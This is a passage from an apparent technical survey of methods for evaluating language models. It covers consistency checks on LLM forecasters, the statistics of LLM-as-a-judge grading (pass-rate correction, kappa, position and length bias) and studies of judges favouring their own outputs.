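In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) studied newer models and found a stronger relationship. They asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next-day return would fall within various ranges, with each question in a separate conversation. They then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked.

One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges that don't overlap, but 0.8167 to the two combined, which is 0.033 more than the sum of the separate probabilities. A bettor who puts a third of a unit on each of the two ranges, and a third against the combined range, is sure to win 0.011 units.

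The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. General ability could also explain this correlation, and some of the models may have seen the stock returns in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.

Consistency also depended heavily on how Andrews and Sarkar asked the questions. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, usually made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent, sometimes by a factor of about ten. Asking it about all 14 ranges in one prompt almost eliminated the contradictions. Ranking models by consistency therefore requires asking them all in the same way. Differences in procedure may also help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested events reliably.

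Training for accuracy can improve consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on news events, rewarding correct answers and well-judged confidence. The model became more consistent on most of Paleka and colleagues' checks, though not on negation. The improvement is expected, since the true probabilities are always consistent, but making a model more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate.

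### Consistency without accuracy

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can pass the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks by always answering 50%. By the rules in the table above, such a forecaster passes seven of the ten checks. The three it fails include both conditional checks, which may partly explain why those two were better guides to accuracy. But even a complete set of checks can't rule out every bad forecaster. Andrews and Sarkar describe one whose forecasts never contradict each other, though it is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

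The second counterexample is a forecaster that Paleka and colleagues built to correct its own contradictions. For each question, it generated related questions, got forecasts from GPT-4o-mini, and adjusted those forecasts as the trader in the arbitrage calculation would. It became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but it didn't reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate.

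This seems to conflict with the guarantee that corrected forecasts score better. An example from Yuan and colleagues helps explain the apparent conflict. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest correction changes both probabilities to 45%. The table shows the squared errors for the two questions in each possible outcome.

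| Outcome | Original forecasts | Corrected forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wins by at least 5% | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |
| Wins by 1% to 5% | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 | 0.3025 + 0.2025 = 0.505 |
| Doesn't win by 1% | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |

The total error falls in every case, and Dragonevskiy (2026) proves in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that this kind of correction always reduces it. But in the last row, the error on the first question rises from 0.16 to 0.2025. If people care about the first question and the second exists only to check it, the correction has made the forecast worse.

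Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of removing contradictions from GPT-5.1's forecasts on 1,587 real questions. They measured accuracy only on those questions, not on the related ones they had generated.

| Method | Contradictions between nested events | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest correction that makes the forecasts consistent | Eliminated | 2.8% better |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile its forecasts | Eliminated | 4.0% worse |
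| Training a second model on outcomes and consistency | 83% lower | 9.3% better |
| The same, without the reward for consistency | 37% lower | 9.7% better |
| The same as the third row, without GPT-5.1's reasoning | 79% lower | 2.7% better |

Two methods eliminated the contradictions, but one made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model did best, and removing the reward for consistency made no significant difference to its accuracy. Most of the improvement depended on letting it read the reasons behind each forecast, which could help it decide which of two conflicting forecasts to trust.

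Rewarding consistency, like rewarding self-agreement, can damage a model. Dragonevskiy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on facts while penalising it for contradictions that a bettor could exploit. Contradictions between statements and their negations fell about a hundredfold, but in two of the four runs the final model did no better than chance on chains of simple inferences. When training failed, the model sometimes assigned a probability of 50% to everything and sometimes assigned extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts. Adding a penalty for wrong probabilities on statements known to be true or false largely solved the problem, but it required reference answers.

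### Rating a model by its consistency as a judge

A 2025 proposal uses consistency to predict a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. These votes give each model an Elo score, a rating system that comes from chess. Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, had 24 models act as judges of answers from other models. For each pair of models being compared, let p be the share of contests in which the judge prefers the first model, with ties counting as half. The judge's consistency is

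1 − 4 × (average of p(1 − p))

which is 1 if the judge always prefers the same model in each pair and 0 if its preferences are evenly split. Across the 24 judges, this score had a correlation of 0.91 with the judge's own Elo score. No one had to check whether the judge's choices were right.

But a high score doesn't require good judgement. Suppose one model gives the better answer to 80% of the prompts. A perfect judge prefers it 80% of the time and gets a consistency score of 1 − 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. A judge that ignores the content and always prefers that model's writing style scores 1. A judge that is right half the time and picks at random the other half prefers the better model 65% of the time and scores only 0.09. The method works if weak judges mostly make random errors, but systematic errors raise the score. Ramaswamy and colleagues removed one systematic error by showing the answers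 in both orders equally often, so a judge that always picks the first answer scores 0.

The judges fell into three groups by ability. The correlation was 0.74 in the low group and 0.76 in the middle group, but only 0.12 among the strongest models. Each group was small and Elo scores are noisy, so the exact figures are uncertain. As with the translation metrics discussed earlier, the high correlation across all the systems came mostly from separating weak systems from strong ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't yet distinguish between the best models.

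## One language model as judge

Developers mostly use LLM judges to grade other systems, and they report the share of answers that the judge passes. That share depends on both the quality of the answers and the judge's error rates. Comparing two systems by their pass rates therefore assumes that the judge errs equally often on both. In one test where this was false, the judge put the weaker system 13 points ahead. When comparing two answers, some judges give almost the same verdicts when rerun but change many of them when the answers swap places. However, on questions with checkable answers, the best judges now pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

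### How a judge grades

The developer writes a prompt with a question, one or two answers, and grading instructions. The instructions often include a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as correctness and style. The judge either grades a single answer, with a score or a pass/fail verdict, or compares two answers and names a winner or a tie.

The method became popular after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared language models with people as judges. The paper introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. On the first question of each pair, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed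 with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%.

GPT-4 did much worse at grading maths. Zheng and colleagues gave it wrong answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. It did so in 6 cases when told to solve the problem before grading, and in 3 when it solved the problem in a separate conversation and was then given that solution as a reference. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems, but reading a wrong answer first misled it. So a model that can answer a question can't necessarily grade other answers to it.

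### From pass rate to accuracy

Let θ be the share of a system's answers that are good. The judge passes good answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and it passes bad ones at a rate of one minus its specificity, so

pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this formula from epidemiology, where it relates the share of people who test positive to the share who are ill. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, it passes 42% of the answers from a system that is right 20% of the time, and 87% from one that is right 95% of the time. This judge overrates systems that are right less than 75% of the time and underrates those that are right more often, which makes good and bad systems look more alike.

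Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 70% of the outputs from each of two systems, and its sensitivity is 0.9 on both. If its specificity on the first system is 0.8, that system's true rate is 0.5/0.7 = 71%. If its specificity on the second is 0.6, that system's true rate is 0.3/0.5 = 60%. Specificity could be lower on the second system if its mistakes are more plausible, so the judge misses more of them. Someone comparing only the pass rates would think the systems were equally good.

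The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with quality, such as one that flips a coin or passes everything. A change of one point in the pass rate changes the corrected estimate by 1/J points, so the correction becomes unstable as J approaches zero. Uncertainty about the judge's error rates has a similar effect. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as

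[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / J²

where p is the pass rate over n answers, s₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ good answers, and s₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ bad ones. Having the judge grade millions more answers shrinks only the first term. The table applies the formula to the example, with a pass rate of 70%, a sensitivity of 0.9, and error rates that someone has measured on 100 good and 100 bad answers.

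| Specificity | J | Corrected estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 75% | ±6 points |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 71% | ±7 points |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 67% | ±8 points |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 60% | ±10 points |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 50% | ±14 points |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 33% | ±22 points |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0% | ±45 points |

Language models used as judges often have low specificity, meaning they approve incorrect work. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 models wrote feedback on 366 buggy Python programs and then judged one another's feedback. Most approved almost all the feedback, whether or not it was correct. A high Elo rating didn't predict skill at catching mistakes.

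If a judge flags no faults, no correction formula can estimate from that count how many it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a judge that looked for faults in AI agents carrying out transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and in one batch of conversations it flagged nothing.

A more accurate judge needs less correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used such a judge to decide whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. In a sample that people checked, the judge correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which gives a J of 0.84. The paper acknowledges that applying these rates to all 65,704 pairs assumes the rates stay constant.

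### A judge that errs more on one system

Lee and colleagues' correction still works when a new system is much better or worse than the one used to measure the judge's error rates, as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. If so, a developer could measure the error rates once and reuse them for every system. Fiedler (2026) tested this on questions with known answers in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

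Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The judge read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct option. These are the results for biology with Mistral Large as the judge:

| | Gemma | Qwen | Gemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | 4.8 points |
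| Judge's sensitivity | 0.746 | 0.988 | |
| Judge's specificity | 0.348 | 0.395 | |
| Pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
| Corrected with the error rates for Qwen | 24.4% | 57.7% | About −33 points |

The judge rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct answers but only about 1% of Qwen's. Some of the rejections may have been fair, because a model can pick the right option after poor reasoning, and the answer key only records the option. But anyone comparing the models' accuracy by their pass rates would have picked the less accurate one.

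The correction made the error worse. When the correction uses the same error rates for both systems, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J, here −12.7/0.383 = −33 points. As long as J is positive, a shared correction can't change which system is ahead, even if the ranking is wrong. Using separate error rates for each system removed the false confidence, but the 95% interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

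Checking whether the judge treats both systems alike doesn't fully solve the problem. In mathematics, the difference in J between the two models was small enough to be due to chance. Their true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but the raw scores put Gemma 4.6 points behind and the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind. In law, the raw gap of 2.5 points nearly matched the true gap of 2.6, but only because the judge overrated both models by similar amounts.

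### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Developers usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, and some of that agreement is luck. If people pass 90% of answers and a judge passes 90% at random, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the sum, over all labels, of the share of answers one rater gives a label multiplied by the share the other rater gives it. Kappa is 0 for the random judge and 1 for a judge that always agrees with people.

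Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 pairs from JudgeBench (where one answer is objectively correct) and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench (where one answer is marked as better). On MT-Bench, raw agreement with people was 79% to 85%, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. They conclude that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability by 34 to 41 percentage points, and that "85% agreement" corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

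Chance can't explain a gap that large. Rearranging the definition gives

agreement − κ = (1 − agreement) × chance agreement / (1 − chance agreement)

With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, which is 15 points lower than the raw agreement. With three equally common labels, the same agreement gives a kappa of 0.775, which is only 7.5 points lower.

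The two figures probably cover different comparisons. Norman and colleagues leave out human ties when they calculate raw agreement, but they appear to include them in kappa. The 2023 results support this. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time without ties and 66% with them, and 66% agreement on three equally common labels gives a kappa of (0.66 − 0.33)/0.67 = 0.49. RewardBench has no ties, and the two figures are consistent there. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.90, close to the 0.91 expected for two equally common labels.

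Most of the reported gap on MT-Bench therefore seems to come from ties rather than chance. A kappa of 0.48 also looks less worrying when compared with that of the human voters, who agreed with one another 63% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.45 on the same assumption.

The ranking of judges depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 came 17th on MT-Bench and 5th on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench kappas are so close that small differences change the ranks a lot, but the benchmarks also measure different abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its much newer GPT-5.4 scored almost the same on MT-Bench (0.45 and 0.46), but 0.31 and 0.61 on JudgeBench. Matching people's preferences on MT-Bench is weak evidence that a judge can tell which of two answers is correct.

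### Position and length

Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were highly reliable but favoured answers in one position. When asked for each verdict several times at the least random setting, the judges scored 0.992 and 0.988 for repeatability, where 1 is perfect. Position bias was measured by showing every pair of answers in both orders and taking the difference between one position's share of wins and a half. It was 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

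The bias scores are hard to interpret. If a judge never declares a tie and picks the same answer in both orders, each position wins once, so only pairs where the verdict flips can favour a position. Qwen's flip rate on MT-Bench is 18.9%, which can produce a bias of at most 0.095. The reported bias is twice that, so ties or some detail of the calculation must account for the rest.

The flip rates are clearer evidence. Swapping the order of the answers changed Qwen's verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs, though its verdicts almost never changed when the order stayed the same. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 4% and 2%. Across the judges tested, the median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, so order mattered more where the right answer was harder to identify.

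Zheng and colleagues had already suggested a remedy for position bias in 2023. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and an answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times. Otherwise the result is a tie. This doubles the number of comparisons and turns some real differences into ties, but it stops position from deciding the winner. The remedy works because swapping two answers doesn't change their quality. Length and style biases are harder to remove because changing an answer's length or style may well change its quality.

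To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and added a reworded copy of each list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Norman and colleagues instead measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, which was below 0.011 for all 21 judges.

This suggests that a general preference for long answers is no longer a major problem, at least on MT-Bench with the one prompt tested. But the correlation, unlike the padding test, doesn't hold quality constant. If the longer answers were slightly worse on average, a bias towards length could cancel out a preference for quality and leave the correlation near zero.

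Style can affect scores in other ways. When Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 3,000 high-quality conversations, GPT-4's rating of its answers rose from 2.7 to 5.9 out of 10, but its score on MMLU rose only from 35% to 37%. Some of the rise in GPT-4's rating probably reflected better answers, since the original model hadn't learned to follow instructions. But a developer who treated the rating as a measure of knowledge would have greatly overestimated how much the model's knowledge had improved.

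Judges may also favour their own answers. Zheng and colleagues looked for this but had too little data to tell.

### Verdicts that don't follow the rubric

A rubric lists criteria for the judge to consider, but the verdict may not depend on them. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena users. Four judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues measured how well the five scores predicted that verdict, first using a weighted sum and then a more flexible formula that included squares and products of the scores.

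| Judge | Variation in verdicts that the rubric scores didn't explain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–90% |

The unexplained part isn't necessarily noise. The prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the kind of question, so a judge could reasonably give more weight to correctness in maths and to style in poetry. A single formula for all questions wouldn't capture this. The judges are old or small by today's standards, so the percentages may not apply to the best current judges.

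A more serious problem is that the scores for most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, so the five scores contained little more information than one. A high score for style might only mean that the judge rated the whole answer highly. Using the separate scores to decide what to improve assumes that the judge can distinguish the criteria, which these judges mostly couldn't do.

Neither problem is visible in the final ranking. Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, after which the rubric scores explained 99.8% of the variation. Each rating combines hundreds of verdicts, so inconsistencies on individual questions can largely cancel out. A stable ranking is therefore poor evidence that the judge applied the rubric to each answer.

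### Answers with more than one reasonable rating

Sensitivity and specificity only make sense if each answer is either good or bad. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that many answers have no single correct rating. Whether a comment is toxic can depend on its readers' culture, and people can reasonably disagree about how long a helpful answer should be.

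Researchers usually validate a judge by having several people choose one rating each, combining their choices into a "gold" label, and counting how often the judge matches it. This hides the difference between people who think only one rating is right and people who would accept more than one. Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to select every rating they consider reasonable, and call the selected ratings a *response set*.

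Suppose 20% of people think a comment can only be rated toxic, 30% think it can only be rated not toxic, and 50% would accept either rating. If those who accept both choose "toxic" 80% of the time when they have to pick one, "toxic" gets 20% + 40% = 60% of the votes and becomes the gold label. If they choose it only 20% of the time, "toxic" gets 20% + 10% = 30% and loses, even though everyone's opinion of the comment is the same in both cases.

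In the first case, validation counts a judge's answer of "not toxic" as wrong, even though 80% of people would accept it and only 70% would accept "toxic". A judge that resolves most ambiguous cases this way will look much worse than one that happens to share the raters' habit. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because the votes don't show how people chose between ratings they found equally reasonable.

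The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets, so the format of the human ratings can change which judge a developer picks.

The MT-Bench data contain signs of the same problem. When people disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its explanation. People considered GPT-4's verdict reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. Some may have found the explanation persuasive, but many disagreements were probably not clear errors by either side. The 85% figure excludes ties, which removes many of the comparisons where more than one verdict is reasonable.

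### Cost and checkable answers

A language model judge is much cheaper than a human one. At the prices Norman and colleagues list, reading a 2,000-token comparison costs one cent with Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive model they tested, and 0.03 cents with GPT-oss 120B. Writing the short verdict adds little. A developer can therefore afford to grade thousands of answers after every change to a system.

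The best judges are also accurate when one of the answers is objectively correct. The table shows some results from JudgeBench, which includes maths and coding questions. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Price per million input tokens | Agreement with the correct label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 | 96.4% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| GPT-oss 120B | $0.15 | 85.4% | 0.69 |
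| GPT-4o | $2.50 | 66.7% | 0.31 |
| Qwen 3 8B | $0.20 | 64.5% | 0.29 |

The raw figures for the top two judges may be slightly too high, since they may leave out some pairs. On balanced labels, the two judges' kappas correspond to about 92% and 94% agreement. Several judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, might do better with full step-by-step reasoning, which Norman and colleagues turned off or limited. Either way, the best judges in early 2026 were far ahead of GPT-4o, which came out in 2024.

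Even a judge that makes many errors can identify large differences between systems. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when chatbots were closely matched, and nearly 100% of the time when they were most unequal. To compare similar systems, a developer needs to know the judge's error rates on each one, and measuring those rates takes human labels. Lee and colleagues show that when the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and below about 85%, using those labels to grade the system directly gives a more precise estimate than using them to correct the judge.

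## Judges that grade their own outputs

When developers use an LLM judge to compare several models, the judge often grades its own answers or those of a closely related model. Treating the scores as measures of quality assumes that the judge's errors don't depend on which model wrote the answer. Judges often vote for their own wrong answers, but they also vote for other models' wrong answers to the same questions. In one large set of tests, this general tendency to vote for wrong answers on those questions explained about 90% of the apparent self-preference, though less in the biggest models. A judge that doesn't favour its own answers can still overrate them, because it is worst at marking the questions it got wrong.

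### Two reasons a judge might overrate itself

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, and *family preference* is its tendency to favour those of related models, such as a smaller version from the same developer. Either could come from a preference for familiar styles. Deutsch and colleagues argued that translation metrics favour outputs like the ones they would generate, and LLM judges may do the same.

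A judge may also miss the mistakes that it would make itself. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will write "Sydney" and then mark it as correct. It will do the same for any other model that writes "Sydney", so this isn't favouritism. But it still raises the judge's own score more than anyone else's, because many of the other models' errors are on questions that the judge can answer, and it can catch those.

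Suppose a judge and a rival each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge accepts every correct answer. It also accepts 10% of wrong answers to questions it solved and 50% of wrong answers to questions it missed, whoever wrote them.

| | Judge's own answers | Rival's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong, on questions the judge solved | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong, on questions the judge missed | 20 | 5 |
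| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 10 | 1.5 + 2.5 = 4 |
| Pass rate | 90% | 84% |

The judge puts itself six points ahead of an equally good rival without paying any attention to authorship.

### Early evidence from news summaries

A judge may usually prefer its own answers because they are better, not because it is biased. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) partly addressed this problem in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between their own summaries and those of other models or people. For each pair of models, the two self-preference scores added up to more than 1. If one model prefers its own summaries 70% of the time and the other prefers its own 60% of the time on the same articles, at least one of them must be overrating itself. As with the consistency checks on forecasters,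 the scores don't show which one is wrong.

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better, self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition. They also swapped the labels showing the source of each summary. On one of their two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then each preferred the summary labelled as its own. On the other collection, the swap made no clear difference.

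### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Tasks with checkable answers let researchers separate justified self-preference from the harmful kind. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on mathematics, factual questions and programming. They focused on cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a MATH500 problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was correct, it still preferred its own 86% of the time.

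Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one. Suppose the judge is right on 96 of 100 such questions and the rival is right on the other 4. If the judge prefers its own answer on 95 of the 96 and on 3 of the 4, its preference for its own answer is correct 95 times out of 98, or 97%. But it still rejects three of the rival's four correct answers. In Chen and colleagues' tests, stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but were generally more likely to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong.

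### A baseline from other models' wrong answers

These results don't show whether the judge favours its own wrong answers or simply can't mark those questions. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a test to tell the difference:

1. Find questions where the judge's own answer is worse than a competing answer.
2. Measure the probability that the judge votes for its own answer.
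3. Replace the judge's answer with one from another model that is also worse than the competing answer, and measure the probability again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

The question is equally difficult for the judge both times, so any difference should come from the answer it is judging. Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and Chen, with 37,448 comparisons in all. The table shows some results for MMLU. The third column is the second column minus the reported excess.

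| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for another model's wrong answer | Excess | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 | 173 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 42.5% | 10.3 | 111 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0% | 47.1% | 12.9 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6% | 50.5% | 17.1 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 | 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 | 145 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 | 58 |

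On average, the baseline explained 89.6% of the self-preference in the original measurements. The remainder was statistically significant in about half of the experiments.

The reduction varied widely between judges, which the average doesn't show. Some judges voted for their own wrong answers less often than for other models' wrong answers, which counts as a reduction of more than 100% and offsets smaller reductions elsewhere. On MATH500, the average reduction was 99%, but Qwen2.5-72B's self-preference fell only from 54% to 20%. The Qwen2.5-72B figure comes from only 20 questions, though the excess in the table above also grows with model size in both families.

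The early evidence fared worst. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news summary experiments, using GPT-5 to decide which summary was better. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior ones. The result depends on GPT-5 having correctly identified the inferior summaries, and the samples contained only 59 to 173 summaries.

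The baseline could mislead if the other models' mistakes were easier to spot than the judge's own. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise.

The remaining 10% measures favouritism, which is only part of what distorts a comparison between models. In the invented example above, the judge treats all wrong answers to a question alike, so its excess over the baseline would be zero, but it still gives itself a six-point lead. A researcher who wants to know whether models recognise and favour themselves should subtract the baseline, but a developer choosing between models should keep it, because the judge's difficulty with its own errors also affects the ranking.

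Chen and colleagues found that having judges reason at length before giving a verdict reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues, using the baseline, got inconsistent results when they asked judges to reason step by step, and Qwen models showed more self-preference.

### Newer judges and pass/fail criteria

Asking a judge to check specific criteria leaves less room for taste than asking which answer is better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether using such criteria removes self-preference. Twelve models wrote programs for 177 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and then judged whether each program would pass a series of tests. Running the programs showed which judgments were correct.

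For each judge, Pombal and colleagues calculated

self-preference ratio = share of its own failed tests that it marks as passed / the same share for unrelated models

The ratio compares how often a judge wrongly passes its own failures with how often it wrongly passes other models' failures, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, GPT-oss-120B had 6.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 1.8 and Qwen3-235B had 0.8. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its high ratio doesn't mean that it often passed its own failures. A judge that wrongly passed 20% of its own failures and 1% of other models' would have the same ratio.

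Because GPT-5's bugs might be harder for any judge to spot, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had marked them. GPT-5's ratio was still 14, 15 and 7 in the three harder groups, and 0 in the easiest, so general difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole effect. But GPT-5 may have solved many of the problems that other models failed, which would make their bugs easier for it to find. The grouping doesn't account for this, because it reflects difficulty for the average judge. Roytburg and colleagues' method avoids the problem by comparing answers to the same question.

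Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people. It had no answer key, so they used a majority vote of five models instead. Compared with how it scored other models, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, which could change a ranking of leading models.

Evidence of family preference was weaker on HealthBench. Gemma 3 27B overrated the small Gemma 3 4B by 4.4 points, but the unrelated Qwen3-30B overrated it by 4.9, so weaker judges may share this error. GPT-5 underrated GPT-oss-120B, its closest relative in the test, by 1.5 points.

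Models differ in whether they favour their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models compare their own answers with others of supposedly equal quality. Eight favoured their own, nine favoured the others and three showed little preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time whichever answer was shown first, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19% of the time, compared with a baseline of 42%.

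Yang and colleagues take the baseline from comparisons between two other models' answers, intending it to remove general preferences, such as one for long answers. However, they count each pair from both sides, so the baseline should equal half the share of pairs on which the judge makes a firm choice, whatever style the judge prefers. A judge that both prefers and writes long answers will therefore still appear to favour itself.

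The method also assumes that two other judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, can tell when answers are equally good. The two judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.66, and their verdicts on whether two answers were equal matched human experts' verdicts on 80% of a deliberately difficult sample. Claude Sonnet 4.5's result could therefore mean that it underrates its own answers or that the other two judges overrate them.

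### Pulling judges towards their consensus

If some judges overrate and others underrate themselves, averaging their scores should cancel some of the bias. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to correct individual judges without human labels. Ten models answered a set of prompts and judged one another's answers, which gave each model an Elo score from each judge. A small neural network then learned to adjust how much each comparison changes the scores. One of its inputs is how closely each answer resembles the judge's own, which may be a sign of self-preference. Training moves each judge's scores towards the average of all the judges' original scores.

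Zhang and colleagues tested the result on 100 new prompts that people had also judged:

| Scores | Spread between judges, in Elo points | Average correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Original judges | 194 | 0.65 |
| Corrected judges | 71 | 0.81 |
| Corrected, without comparing answers with the judge's own | 66 | 0.51 |
| Average of the original judges | None (one shared score) | 0.89 |

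The correction helped, but simply averaging the original scores worked better. Much of the improvement may therefore come from moving the judges' scores towards a consensus that was already good. All of these correlations are uncertain because there were only ten models to rank.

The method no longer has to assume that a judge's errors are independent of authorship, but it assumes instead that the consensus is right. Zhang and colleagues offer a simplified argument for it. If a judge's bias is ε and the average bias is ε̄, the correction changes the judge's bias to

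αε + (1 − α)ε̄

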